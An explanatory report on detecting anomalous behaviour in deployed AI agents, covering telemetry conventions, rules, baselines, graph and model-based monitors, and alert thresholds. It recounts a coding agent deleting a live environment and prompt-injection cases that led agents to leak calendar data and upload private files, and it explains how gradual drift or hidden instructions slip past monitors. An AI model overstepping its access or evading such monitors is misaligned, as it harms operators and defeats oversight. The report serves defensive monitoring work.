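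Two agents can therefore both follow the conventions and still use different names for the same attribute. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* says instrumentation built for version 1.36 or earlier should keep producing its old format unless the user switches to the new one. Version 1.37 replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, so a detector that looks only for the new name will not find the provider in a trace from older instrumentation. Other projects had their own names before OpenTelemetry's conventions existed. Anhaia, in *GenAI Semantic Conventions in 2026*, describes a dashboard that misses 40% of spans because one library records the model name as `llm.model_name`. Anhaia counts eleven attributes that have stayed the same for twelve months and seven that have not.

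Fngi warns that a dashboard can lose data this way without producing an error. In a detector, the same failure could look like good behaviour. If an update renames the attribute that holds the payment amount, a rule against payments above 20,000 will stop matching, and the invoice agent will appear never to break it.

A change in recording format can also look like a change in behaviour. Before version 1.37, instrumentation recorded a separate event for every message in a conversation, but later versions group the messages together. A detector that had learned the usual number of events per run would register a sharp drop after the update, even if the agent did the same work. Attributes can also move. An earlier version of the agent conventions listed the model that actually replied among the attributes of the `invoke_agent` span. A later copy of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for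 GenAI agent and framework spans* no longer lists it there, so a detector has to look for it in the `chat` spans.

Developers have several ways to handle attribute names that differ or change. A proposal by Kube Agentic Networking, a project for agents on the Kubernetes computing platform, would translate other vocabularies into OpenTelemetry's before storing the data. Drupal's *[Layer 2] Align ai_observability OTel emission to GenAI semantic conventions (gen_ai.*)*, a proposal for the website software Drupal, would record the old and new names side by side until a later release. Fngi recommends treating attribute names as a contract with a version number and checking regularly that a dashboard still covers the data it should.

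A detector's rules would probably be safest in a small vocabulary of their own, such as agent, tool, amount and destination, with a separate translation for each version of the conventions. Storing the version with each baseline would help an operator tell a change in the agent from a change in its instrumentation. Greptime considers it reasonable to build on the conventions now because the core concepts have settled, though it sells a database for this kind of data.

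### What the format leaves out

TinyFish argues that the conventions serve developers looking for bugs better than they serve auditors. Their attributes identify the software that ran, but not who authorised it to act or under what limits. The conventions have no place to record whether policy permitted a tool call or whether a person approved it, though they do include a standard event for the result of a quality evaluation.

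The invoice agent's trace records the payment of 1,200, but a detector can't tell from it whether someone in accounts payable set the task or whether the limit was still 20,000 that morning. The conventions allow instrumentation to record the agent's standing instructions, again only if the operator opts in. Those instructions are what the builder told the model, which may differ from what the company permits. For instance, the maintenance agent's instructions never mentioned tickets.

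An operator can add its own attributes, such as the number of the ticket for the task, the version of the declared profile in force and a reference to any approval. Its own detectors can then look these up. A detector at another company could not interpret the attributes and probably could not open the ticket.

Kube Agentic Networking would standardise one of the missing facts by sending the identifier of the user who delegated authority with the trace. It would use W3C Baggage, a common way of attaching labels to a request as it passes from one program to the next. A tool server could then determine which employee an agent was acting for, but not what that employee was allowed to delegate. Outside services might also receive the label, so a company may want to remove it from requests that leave its network.

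### Private data

A detector often needs the contents of prompts and tool calls, which are also the most sensitive part of a trace. The invoice agent's traces could contain suppliers' bank details and the home addresses of sole traders. The maintenance agent's traces could contain a password left in the code. Recording this material creates another copy that attackers could steal or employees could misuse.

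OpenTelemetry describes three ways to handle content:

- Leave it out, which is the default.
- Put it in the spans, which suits test systems and cases where the storage meets any privacy rules that apply.
- Store it separately and put only a reference in the span, which OpenTelemetry recommends for live systems with sensitive or very large data.

Separate storage lets a company give its engineers the structure of every run and reserve the contents for a few investigators, but it also makes sharing harder. Before the conventions moved to their new repository, their text still listed a common way of recording references to the contents as work to be done. A detector from another supplier may therefore be unable to follow a reference, even if it has permission.

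OpenTelemetry allows software to modify content before storing it, so operators can keep only part of it. For example, an operator could replace each supplier's bank account number with a scrambled code that is always the same for that account. A detector could then notice a payment to a new account without handling the account number. Wang advises companies to decide, before they turn recording on, which systems may capture content, what to filter, where the data may go, how long to keep it and who may retrieve it.

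### Volume

Agent traces are also large. Snowflake, which sells storage for them, explains that they run longer than traces of ordinary applications and contain more and bigger spans. Much of the bulk can come from repetition, because each call to the model includes the conversation so far. Suppose every call adds *k* tokens (fragments of words) to the prompt and a run makes *n* calls. If every `chat` span stores its full input, the total is

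*k* + 2*k* + … + *nk* = *kn*(*n* + 1)/2.

If an agent makes 100 calls and each adds 1,000 tokens to the prompt, a log that stores the full prompt for every call will hold about 5 million tokens, although the final prompt has only 100,000. Storing each message once would avoid most of this repetition, but the detector would then have to reassemble the conversation.

Many operators keep only a sample of their traces to save money. A sample may be enough to learn an agent's ordinary behaviour, but it is a poor way to catch a rare event. An operator that keeps one trace in ten at random has a one in ten chance of keeping the single run in which the invoice agent changed a supplier's bank details.

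Choosing which traces to keep is difficult at the start of a run. Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, instrumentation should supply a few attributes immediately, including the type of operation, the provider and the requested model, because they can help with this choice. None of these shows whether the agent will later do something odd. An operator can wait until each run ends and keep only the unusual ones, but must store every run in full until then.

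### Records split between systems

When an agent calls a tool on a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, the agent's software and the server may each produce a separate trace with nothing to connect them. The agent's software can link the two by sending its trace identifier with the call. An MCP document with final status specifies that the identifier goes in the message's `_meta` field. OpenObserve, a monitoring vendor, notes that the same method works for a tool server on the same machine and for one across the internet, because the identifier is in the message itself rather than in the headers of a web request.

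Both the agent and the server have to support the method. According to *strands.tools.mcp.mcp_instrumentation*, from the documentation of the Strands Agents framework, the framework's instrumentation can add the identifier to outgoing calls but can connect the server's spans only when the server runs in the same process as the agent. Even that relies on altering internal parts of version 1 of the standard MCP software package. Version 2 passes the identifier on by itself.

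Calls from one agent to another can have the same problem. Drupal's *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans (map tags to gen_ai.conversation.id)* reports that its system records which agent called which, but only as prefixes in a free-form list of tags. A detector that can't interpret those prefixes would pick up a helper agent's work but couldn't identify which agent had started it.

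Sharing a trace identifier also doesn't give either side access to the other's data. If the invoice agent's software sends its trace identifier with a payment order, the bank can attach its own span to the same trace, but that span stays in the bank's systems. The company whose money moved may not be able to see the bank's span or the vendor's part of the trace unless its contracts give it access.

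## Detecting departures with rules, baselines and model review

A detector compares a trace with an expectation and records a finding if they differ. A rule against contacting a known criminal server works for any agent and needs almost no information about it, while a language model that judges whether a payment was proper needs the invoice, the task and the company's current limits. More information lets a detector judge more kinds of behaviour, but somebody has to gather it for each agent and keep it up to date.

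### Fixed rules

The simplest rules look for signatures, which are signs of known problems. One rule in Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* detects when a steganography tool, which hides data inside ordinary files, runs in an agent's environment. Another detects commands that search for cloud passwords and keys. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform*, Google also looks for connections to known malicious addresses and for reverse shells, which let an outsider type commands on the machine.

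An operator can apply these rules to the invoice agent and the maintenance agent without knowing what either is for. Purpose still matters a little, because if an engineer asks the maintenance agent to find passwords left in the code, its search may look like credential theft.

Other rules come from the declared profile. For the invoice agent, a program can check whether a payment exceeds 20,000, whether its destination is on the list, and whether the agent has made more than fifteen payments in an hour. These rules need a profile for each agent but no history, and an investigator can see at once why one of them produced a finding.

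*MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) suggests a way to write one rule for many agents. It describes a system, designed by researchers at the bank Barclays, for supervising agents while they run. The system scores each agent from 0 to 3 on twelve criteria, which cover how independently the agent acts, how much it adapts and how much it remembers between sessions. Dividing the total by 36 gives an index between 0 and 1, which determines which of four tiers the agent belongs to. A rule can then forbid all agents in a tier from running system commands without approval. However, the index measures how much freedom an agent has without accounting for its purpose. The two example agents could easily fall in the same tier, and a ban on commands that suits the invoice agent would stop the maintenance agent from running its tests.

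A rule also covers only what its author thought of. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business that was assigned a routine bug fix in December 2025. The agent decided the most efficient solution was to delete the live environment and rebuild it, which caused a 13-hour outage. No standard security alarm went off, because the agent was using access it legitimately had. A rule requiring approval before deleting a live environment would have caught this, but someone would have had to foresee that a bug fix might lead to such a deletion.

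### Checks on the order of steps

Some violations consist of permitted steps in the wrong order. The invoice agent may submit payments, but only after it has compared the documents. A finite-state machine can check this. It is a program that keeps track of one current state and has a table of the events that move it to another state. For a single invoice, the table might look like this:

| Current state | Event in the trace | New state |
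|---|---|---|
| New | The agent reads the invoice, purchase order and delivery note | Read |
| Read | The documents match and the amount is 20,000 or less | Cleared |
| Read | The documents do not match, or the amount is above 20,000 | Held |
| Held | Someone in accounts payable approves the payment | Cleared |
| Cleared | The agent submits the payment | Paid |
| New, Read, Held or Paid | The agent submits a payment | Violation |

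For the bill of 1,200, the machine moves from New to Read, then to Cleared, then to Paid. If the agent skips the comparison, the machine is still in Read when the payment arrives and reports a violation, even if the right supplier receives the right sum. Paying the same bill twice is also a violation, because the machine is already in Paid when the second payment arrives.

The machine ignores every event that is not in its table, so its state doesn't change when the agent opens forty old invoices or retries the exchange-rate service. The method suits agents that choose their own steps, because it constrains only the few whose order matters. It also works on an agent's first day and after a change of model, because it uses no history.

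The company would need a separate machine for each invoice, but Wang and colleagues describe MI9's machines as organised by agent. If the invoice agent read two bills before paying either, a machine that tracked only the agent could treat a match on one bill as clearance to pay the other.

MI9's rules can specify events, their order and a time limit. In the paper's example, a bank transfer sets the state to pending approval, and MI9 reports a violation if a manager doesn't approve within 60 seconds. The money may be gone by then unless the software holds the transfer until the approval arrives. Wang and colleagues generally keep each rule's pattern below ten events, partly so that people can check it.

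Records may also arrive late or out of order. MI9 allows for some delay, and Wang and colleagues claim that events arriving after that limit could cause missed violations but never false alarms. This claim is hard to reconcile with their example. If the manager approves the transfer in time but the record of the approval arrives too late, the machine will register a transfer without approval and report a violation. This could well happen when the two records come from different systems.

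An order check can confirm that somebody approved a payment, but not that they looked at it. In interviews with Bollinger and colleagues, practitioners said that people review an agent's work less critically as the agent proves useful. People may therefore trust a perfect record of approvals more than they should.

### Statistical baselines

An agent's history makes it possible to ask how unusual an action is, whether or not anyone has written a rule about it. One way to score an action *a* is

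S(*a*) = −log₂ p(*a* | purpose, origin, task),

where *p* is the probability of that action for an agent with this purpose and origin on this task. The score is in bits. An action that the agent takes half the time scores 1 bit, and one that it takes one time in twenty scores about 4.3.

Bollinger and colleagues use a closely related formula, p(*v* | π, θ), which they adapt from research on evaluating AI systems. *v* is a behaviour, π is the context that an observer can see or change, and θ is the properties of the system that nobody can observe directly. An evaluator can keep the system the same, change the context and measure how the probability of the behaviour changes, but someone monitoring a live agent has to learn from the contexts that occur.

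Purpose and task belong to π. Origin is a partial substitute for θ, because an operator may know which model version an agent runs on but not everything that version is disposed to do. If the invoice agent's vendor changes the model without notice, θ changes and the old probabilities may no longer apply.

The paper uses *v* in two ways. In one passage it stands for the actions a monitor should flag, so a high probability means danger. In another it stands for behaviour generally, and the monitor flags whatever is unexpected in its context. The score S(*a*) follows the second usage, so a low probability gives a high score.

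Bollinger and colleagues illustrate the formula with a data backup, which is normal during business hours but suspicious at three in the morning if the data goes to an external server. For an agent that works all night, the destination is probably much better evidence of a problem than the hour.

An operator has to estimate the probabilities in both formulas by counting past actions. The more precisely the operator describes the task, the fewer past runs match it. A baseline for "paying invoices" may draw on thousands of runs, while one for "paying an invoice from a supplier that has changed its name" may draw on three. A narrow baseline may have too little data to be reliable, but a broad one can be misleading.

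### A worked example

Suppose the company has given the invoice agent two more tools, one to query the ledger and one to email suppliers about missing documents, and has updated its profile to match. Of the agent's calls other than comparisons and payments, 70% usually read invoices, 25% query the ledger and 5% send email. One afternoon, 30% read invoices, 20% query the ledger and 50% send email.

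A common way to compare two such mixes is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If P is the observed mix and Q is the usual one, then

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(*i*) log₂ [P(*i*) / Q(*i*)],

where the sum runs over the tools.

| Tool | Usual share | Observed share | Contribution in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoice | 70% | 30% | −0.37 |
| Query ledger | 25% | 20% | −0.06 |
| Send email | 5% | 50% | 1.66 |
| Total | | | 1.23 |

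The divergence can also be calculated from the scores for single actions. Under the usual probabilities, the afternoon's calls score 2.72 bits on average. If the monitor had used probabilities that matched the observed mix, they would have averaged 1.49 bits. The divergence is the difference, 1.23 bits. A divergence of zero would mean that the usual and observed mixes were identical.

The whole positive part of the total comes from the increase in email. The agent may be sending suppliers' bank details to a stranger. Or an accounts-payable clerk may have asked it to email every supplier at the end of the financial year to confirm what the company owes. In that case the mix is exactly what the job requires, but the divergence is still 1.23 bits.

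A baseline for the new task would fix this. If agents confirming balances usually make 25% of their calls to read invoices, 20% to query the ledger and 55% to send email, the afternoon's divergence falls to about 0.01 bits. The usual mix for paying invoices would now diverge from the baseline by about 0.95 bits, so the detector could notice if the agent ignored the clerk and kept paying invoices.

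Even with the right baseline, the number can be misleading. A run of only two calls, both emails, would score 4.32 bits against the usual mix, although two emails in a row may mean nothing. The calculation also ignores the order of the calls and their arguments, so an email to a supplier counts the same as an email to a stranger. If the agent used a tool for the first time, that tool's usual share would be zero and the formula would divide by zero.

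MI9 avoids this last problem by using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each mix with the average of the two and always gives a result between 0 and 1 bit. For the mixes in the table, it gives about 0.22. A receiver therefore needs to know which formula produced a score to interpret it properly.

### Baselines for each goal

MI9 detects drift by comparing an agent's behaviour with a separate baseline for each goal it pursues. Each baseline records how often the agent produces each type of event, uses each tool and follows certain sequences. MI9 compares new frequencies with the baseline using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For quantities such as response time, it uses the Mann–Whitney U test, which ranks old and new measurements together and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. Wang and colleagues give the example of a compliance agent that raises fewer and fewer alerts,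 though its stated goal is still to monitor trading limits. MI9 would treat this as a reason for closer attention, not as a violation.

A detector that uses an agent's goals needs a trustworthy source for them. MI9 relies on the agent to declare changes of goal. It adopts a new baseline only if the declared change fits both a consistent pattern of behaviour and outside information, and it keeps monitoring for manipulated goals. Wang and colleagues give little detail on how to compare the change with this evidence. If the invoice agent says it is now confirming balances, the company could check that claim against the clerk's request. Without a record of the request, the detector would be relying on the word of the agent it is supposed to check.

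A new goal has no baseline, so MI9 first looks for one from a similar goal. If it finds none, it starts with cautious thresholds and refines them as data arrives, or temporarily uses general anomaly detection. Separate tests are needed to show whether a reused baseline works for an agent with a different purpose or origin.

The software around an agent also affects what its baseline can contain. MI9 distinguishes actions, messages between agents, and internal events such as setting a goal or reading from memory. Wang and colleagues note that some frameworks, including LangChain and CrewAI, allow fairly full recording of all three, while OpenAI's development kit mainly exposes actions. Two agents that do the same job in the same way could therefore have different baselines because their builders chose different frameworks.

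MI9's published test provides little evidence about how well these methods work, because Google's Gemini models wrote the 1,033 scenarios, produced the logs and scored the results. By this scoring, MI9 detected 99.81% of violations. A combination of OpenTelemetry and a rule engine detected 93.98%, and the tracing tool LangSmith with the same rule engine detected 68.52%.

Wang and colleagues report a "false positive rate" of 0.0121% for MI9, but they calculate it by dividing false alarms by all detections. The term usually means the share of acceptable runs that a detector flags. They could have reported that share, because the test included 362 scenarios without an attack, but they did not.

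The paper also gives no separate figures for order checks or drift detection, and drift is not among the attack types it lists. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the design still needs validation on live systems. The high scores show that MI9 can perform well on cases that a language model writes and marks, but not how it would perform on a real invoice agent when traces are incomplete and staff change their minds.

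### What to measure

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends measuring more than an agent's speed and errors. Its *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* lists the number of reasoning steps, the choice of tools, how often the agent passes a problem to a person, how often it completes its task and how confident it is in its answers. For example, two invoice agents could be equally fast and make equally few errors while one refers twice as many bills to the accounts staff.

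Bollinger and colleagues asked three specialists in security and AI safety about three kinds of evidence: timing, decisions and output. All three doubted that timing was reliable. They saw little use in examining single decisions but thought the whole course of an attack might reveal more. They considered output the best evidence, especially when a system did far more than its task required. One contrasted a person who disguises a single function in a program with an AI system that disguises the entire codebase.

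The specialists were comparing AI systems that act on their own with people who misuse AI, which is a narrower question than an operator usually faces. Bollinger and colleagues also say that their framework rests on expert judgement and theory, not on tests. Still, disproportion seems promising to measure because it connects behaviour to the task. A detector could compare the number of files an agent opens or changes with the number in earlier tasks of similar size, if someone can define what makes two tasks similar.

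### Updating a baseline

AWS suggests building a baseline for each agent from two to four weeks of data. It recommends updating the baseline weekly if developers are still changing the agent, and monthly or less often if the agent is stable. Baselines need updating because legitimate behaviour changes, so every day will eventually look anomalous compared with the first month.

A baseline recorded over two to four weeks may miss much of an agent's ordinary work. If the company records the invoice agent in June, the baseline will contain no year-end confirmations and perhaps no auditor's visit. In the first December, work that the accounts department does every year could then set off a series of alerts.

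Frequent updates cause the opposite problem, because a harmful change can become part of the baseline. Suppose the invoice agent's share of email rises by one percentage point a week, so that over 45 weeks its mix moves steadily from 70%, 25% and 5% to 30%, 20% and 50%. If the detector compares each week only with the one before, no comparison exceeds 0.002 bits. Against the original baseline, the final week would score 1.23 bits. AWS recommends anomaly detection partly because it can catch gradual drift that never crosses a fixed threshold, but a rolling baseline may miss that drift if it updates too often.

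One remedy is to keep two baselines, a recent one and the last one the agent's owner reviewed. A departure from the recent baseline would suggest a sudden change, and a departure from the reviewed one would suggest a slow change that nobody had examined. The owner could then approve a new baseline or find out why the agent had started sending so much email. AWS also advises comparing anomalies with records of changes to the model and its configuration. For the invoice agent, the company would need to get those records from the vendor.

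### Graphs of interaction between agents

A baseline for each agent can miss a problem in how several agents work together. A detector can represent the agents and their tools as nodes in a graph, with messages and tool calls as edges. The maintenance agent might have edges to its test helpers, and each helper might have an edge to the testing tools. Even a single call from a helper to the accounting system would add a new edge.

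AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP04 Monitor and detect coordination anomalies* recommends comparing the actual connections between agents with the documented ones. It also recommends baselines for message rate, response time and number of errors between each pair of agents. Wang and colleagues' survey of agent operations describes runaway delegation, in which agents keep delegating a task to further agents until the software reaches its depth limit or runs out of time. Each delegation may look normal, but the growing chain is easy to see in a graph.

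*SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) combines a graph with rules and language models. The system first builds a graph of the permitted connections from the descriptions of the agents and tools. During a run, it adds the actual messages and calls. It then checks nodes and edges individually, and also checks whole paths, because a series of acceptable steps can add up to an attack.

SentinelAgent uses one model to check agents for signs of manipulation and faulty tool calls, and another to check messages for hidden instructions. It also compares paths with a library of known attacks. If a path matches but its nodes and edges appear clean, SentinelAgent checks them again more strictly. If it still finds nothing, it refers the case to a person.

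He and colleagues decided against treating every path that SentinelAgent had not predicted as a possible attack, because this would have caused too many false alarms. Instead, a language model uses each agent's role and tools to propose likely forms of abnormal behaviour, and security experts correct the list. This is more practical, but it moves SentinelAgent some way from detecting anomalies towards checking for known problems.

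The paper tests the system in two case studies. One involves an email assistant in which separate agents classify messages, summarise them and reply. In one attack, an email asks the assistant to forward a fake notice from a personnel department, and it does. In another, an email asks what the user is doing, and the assistant replies with details from the user's calendar. The paper acknowledges that these attacks can take the same route through the graph as legitimate replies, so SentinelAgent has to examine the contents of the messages and calls as well as the route.

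The other case study uses Magentic-One, a general-purpose system from Microsoft. A text file contains a program and a false claim that the only way to read the file is to run it. One of the agents warns that running the program could be unsafe and asks the user to confirm. The user does, and the program uploads a private settings file to an outside server. An order check that required human approval would have accepted this run.

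He et al. report that SentinelAgent detected the attacks in both systems. Their case studies show how the method can explain an attack across several agents, but they give no detection rate or false-alarm rate, so they cannot show how often it would interrupt an email assistant's normal work.

Building the graph also requires information from every agent in it. Without the vendor's help, the company could probably draw only the part of the invoice agent's graph where the agent accesses the accounting system.

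### A language model that reads the trace

A language model can read a trace much as an investigator would and judge whether the steps make sense for the task. It can distinguish an email to a supplier from an email to a stranger, even though both use the same tool. To do so, it needs the contents of the calls and a description of what the agent should be doing. For the 86,400 payment, that includes the notice that lowered the limit.

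Google's Agent Anomaly Detection starts with a statistical screen because having a large model read every trace would be expensive. According to Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (2026), the screen scans all traffic for unusual sessions, which a language model then examines in detail. If a case needs closer study, a further layer checks individual tool calls and the history of their parameters. The system works outside the agent's live run, so it does not slow it down. The service was in private preview in September 2026.

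In Google's example, an agent manages an inventory. A user asks for 100 items at a time, and the agent calls its listing tool repeatedly until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. The exchange contains no errors or explicit policy violations, but the statistical screen flags the number and repetition of the calls. The language model then reviews the exchange, classifies it as systematic copying of the catalogue, and explains why. The finding has critical severity and a probability of 95%.

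This example shows what the model adds and what it may lack. Copying the catalogue could be theft or part of the annual stock count. Whether the verdict is correct depends on who the user was and what they had permission to do. Help Net Security reports that Google is working on ways for companies to describe their own rules in ordinary language and test them on past traffic. A company could then tell the detector about the stock count.

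Neither Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* nor Help Net Security describes a test of the system or gives accuracy figures, so it is unclear whether findings with a probability of 95% are correct 95% of the time.

The two-stage design also limits what the model can find, because the model reads only the sessions that the screen flags. If the screen flagged 80% of harmful sessions and the model recognised 90% of those, the system would catch 72%. The model could detect that the maintenance agent's installations lacked a ticket, but the screen would probably never flag them because they are habitual.

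Google Cloud offers the system only for agents that run on its own platform and use its Python development kit. The operator must also record the contents of prompts and responses, which OpenTelemetry's conventions leave out by default. The company could enrol the invoice agent it bought only if the vendor had built it with that kit and hosted it on Google Cloud's platform.

A model that reads traces can make the same kinds of mistake as the agent it monitors. He et al. warn that SentinelAgent may state falsehoods, judge inconsistently or be misled by hostile text. If a fraudster hides an instruction in an invoice, both the invoice agent and the model that reads its trace will read it. A program that checks the payment limit will not follow that instruction, which is one reason to keep simple rules even where a capable model reviews the trace.

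### Anomaly detection and hand-written signatures

Security practitioners disagree about how useful anomaly detection is. Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 practitioners and researchers, including a security engineer with experience in detection who recalled years of attempts to flag unusual behaviour on servers and in browsers automatically. "We never really succeeded at that," the engineer said, adding that hand-written signatures for known threats worked better in practice. Another interviewee expected alerts based on technical traces to include many false alarms and preferred to check whether an agent's output was bad.

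An AI safety researcher among the interviewees disagreed, arguing that anomaly detection is the best available way to find threats that nobody has seen before. A signature can only be written for a threat that someone has already seen or imagined. According to the same paper, agents increasingly write their own software for each deployment, so two similar attacks may have no identifying feature in common.

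Anomaly detection has a basic weakness, however, which is that it misses harmful behaviour that resembles normal work.

The interviews cannot settle the disagreement. The engineer's experience was with servers and browsers, where a detector usually has no written statement of what a user is trying to do. An operator can often know an agent's purpose and task, so a baseline conditioned on them might perform better than the older systems did. But agents vary their steps more than most server programs, which could produce more false alarms. The AI safety researcher was giving an opinion about attacks that had not yet occurred. Bollinger and colleagues add that security teams do not usually record whether an attack involved AI, so there is very little data for a proper comparison.

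For an ordinary company, it probably makes sense to write rules and order checks for everything it can state clearly, and to use anomaly detection to find what it has overlooked. The company can then write new checks for what anomaly detection finds. In He and colleagues' SentinelAgent, analysts review the findings and add newly discovered attacks to the system's library. The maintenance agent's missing tickets could be handled the same way. After a comparison with the company's other maintenance agents revealed them, a finite-state machine with two states, before and after a ticket names the package, would catch the next installation without a ticket.

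## Setting thresholds and testing a detector on other agents

Many detectors give each run a score, such as its divergence from a baseline, and an operator must choose the threshold above which a score becomes a finding. A lower threshold catches more of the runs that need action but also flags more acceptable ones. The best threshold depends on the agent, because some agents go wrong more often than others and some mistakes are more serious.

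### Precision and the base rate

The base rate, *b*, is the share of all runs that need action. The detection rate, *d*, is the share of those runs that the detector flags, and the false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share of acceptable runs that it flags. Out of *N* runs, the detector flags *Nbd* that need action and *N*(1 − *b*)*f* that do not. Precision, the share of flagged runs that did need action, is therefore

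precision = *bd* / [*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*].

Suppose a monitoring service uses one detector for many copies of the two example agents, and each type completes 10,000 runs a day. The detector flags 90% of the runs that need action and 1% of the acceptable ones.

| | Invoice agents | Maintenance agents |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.1% | 2% |
| Runs that need action | 10 | 200 |
| True alerts | 9 | 180 |
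| False alerts | about 100 | 98 |
| Precision | about 8% | about 65% |

The same alert from the same detector is probably a false alarm for an invoice agent but probably correct for a maintenance agent. To decide how seriously to take the alert, a bank would need to know the base rate of unexpected behaviour for that kind of agent.

Before any alert, the odds that a run needs action are 1 to 999 for an invoice agent and 2 to 98 for a maintenance agent. An alert multiplies both by *d*/*f*, which is 90, giving odds of about 1 to 11 and 1.8 to 1. Precision differs because the agents start with different odds, even though the detector multiplies them by the same factor. For invoice alerts to reach 65% precision at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.05%.

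This argument comes from older work on computer intrusions. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small network that produced a million log records a day, twenty of which came from intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine. These figures were assumptions, but the conclusion that false alarms are the limiting factor holds whenever intrusions are rare. Axelsson also expected security officers to learn to ignore alarms that were mostly false, even if they had time to investigate them all. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, still saw no clear understanding of how low a false-alarm rate has to be.

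A false-alarm rate also needs a unit. Axelsson's rate applied to log records, while the 1% in the example applies to whole runs. Suppose a detector checks each step separately, wrongly flags 1% of steps, and flags a run if it flags any step in it. If its errors are independent, it will flag about 40% of acceptable 50-step runs.

### Misleading test scores

Published tests of agent detectors usually contain far more bad runs than an operator would see. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test runs, and that none of the evaluations varied this share.

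Abbasi and colleagues then tested several detectors themselves, one of which had an AUROC of 0.879. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad run scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It does not depend on the base rate, so it can be high even when most alerts would be false. This detector's precision would be about 80% in a test set where about half the runs were attacks, but it was 7.6% when 2% of runs were attacks, or about twelve false alerts for each true one.

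Precision also depends on which harmless runs the test includes. The same detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless runs but 39% of "hard negatives", which are harmless runs that resemble attacks. When attacks made up 2% of runs, its precision was 11.7% if the rest were all ordinary runs and 3.9% if they were all hard negatives. The invoice agent's year-end emails to suppliers would be hard negatives.

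Conversely, a very high base rate can make a detector look better than it is. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that predicts whether a software-writing agent will fail its task. Its precision was 85.9%, but 84.3% of all runs failed. Its F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, was 0.904, lower than the 0.914 it would have scored by flagging every run.

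### Counts without checked labels

Codenotary claims that AgentMon, a monitoring platform it sells, observes more than three million agent interactions a day and flags about 7% of them. Techzine converts this to around 210,000 potentially unsafe or non-compliant events a day. Its article gives no figures for how many of these anyone checked or how many needed action.

The same 7% alert rate can come with very different levels of precision. Suppose AgentMon flags 90% of the interactions that need action. If 6% of all interactions need action, 162,000 of the 210,000 alerts are true and precision is 77%. If only 0.1% need action, 2,700 alerts are true and precision is about 1.3%.

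The total also combines very different events, from exposed passwords to excessive token use, so even with a precision figure for the whole total, readers would know little about how far to trust an alert of either kind.

### Choosing a threshold

An operator can choose a threshold by estimating what each kind of error costs. If a missed run costs *M* and a false alarm costs *F*, the expected daily cost of errors is

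*N*[*b*(1 − *d*)*M* + (1 − *b*)*fF*].

Changing the threshold changes *d* and *f* together. The operator calculates the cost at several thresholds and picks the lowest.

For an invoice agent, suppose a missed run costs 10,000, because a fraudster keeps the money, and a false alarm costs 10, because a clerk needs a few minutes to check an invoice. For a maintenance agent, suppose a miss costs only 100, because a human reviewer usually catches the problem before it reaches the live product, and a false alarm takes 40 worth of an engineer's time. With the same base rates and 10,000 runs a day, the costs might look like this:

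| Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Daily cost, invoice agents | Daily cost, maintenance agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 0.1% | 40,100 | 8,400 |
| Medium | 90% | 1% | 11,000 | 5,900 |
| Low | 98% | 5% | 7,000 | 20,000 |

The low threshold costs least for the invoice agents, and the medium threshold costs least for the maintenance agents. Low precision is not always a reason to reject a detector. Only about 2% of invoice alerts are true at the low threshold, but each true alert saves enough to cover the cost of a thousand false ones.

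The equivalent rule for single runs is to flag a run if the probability that it needs action is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). This threshold is 0.1% for the invoice agents and about 29% for the maintenance agents. The rule requires a real probability, not a score such as 1.23 bits of divergence.

The calculation assumes that someone investigates every alert properly. The low threshold would produce about 510 invoice alerts a day. If the staff had time for only 110 and picked them at random, they would find about two of the ten bad runs. With the medium threshold, they could investigate all of the roughly 110 alerts and find nine. Reading the alerts in order of score would avoid this loss, but it wouldn't help if the staff had stopped believing the alerts, as Axelsson feared. An operator should therefore choose the cheapest threshold that produces no more alerts than people can investigate.

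The costs and the base rate are also uncertain. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) counts both the expense of running a detector and the damage from missed attacks, and notes that an operator may have to estimate the base rate of attacks that nobody knows about. It probably makes sense to repeat the calculation with several plausible base rates. If the same threshold is best each time, the exact base rate matters little.

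An operator can also wait for more evidence before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses these "waiting-time policies" as an alternative to acting on every signal or ignoring signals. Acting on every signal is costly when intruders are rare, and ignoring signals makes the detector useless. For the invoice agent, a second alert from an independent detector with the same error rates would raise precision from about 8% to about 89%. But real detectors are rarely independent, and the year-end emails could easily set off both.

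### Obtaining labelled runs

An operator measures a detector's detection rate on runs that someone has confirmed as needing action, and its false-alarm rate on runs confirmed as acceptable. Runs that need action are hard to find because they are rare. If 0.1% of invoice runs need action, a person who labels a thousand randomly chosen runs can expect to find one.

*TraceDance* (2026) uses small programs to search traces from deployed agents for a described behaviour, then has a language model confirm the candidates. For the same spending on model use, this method found more confirmed cases than having the model read the traces directly. It can collect examples, but it can't provide a base rate or a fair detection rate, because cases the programs miss are never labelled. Labelling a random sample of the remaining runs would help correct for this.

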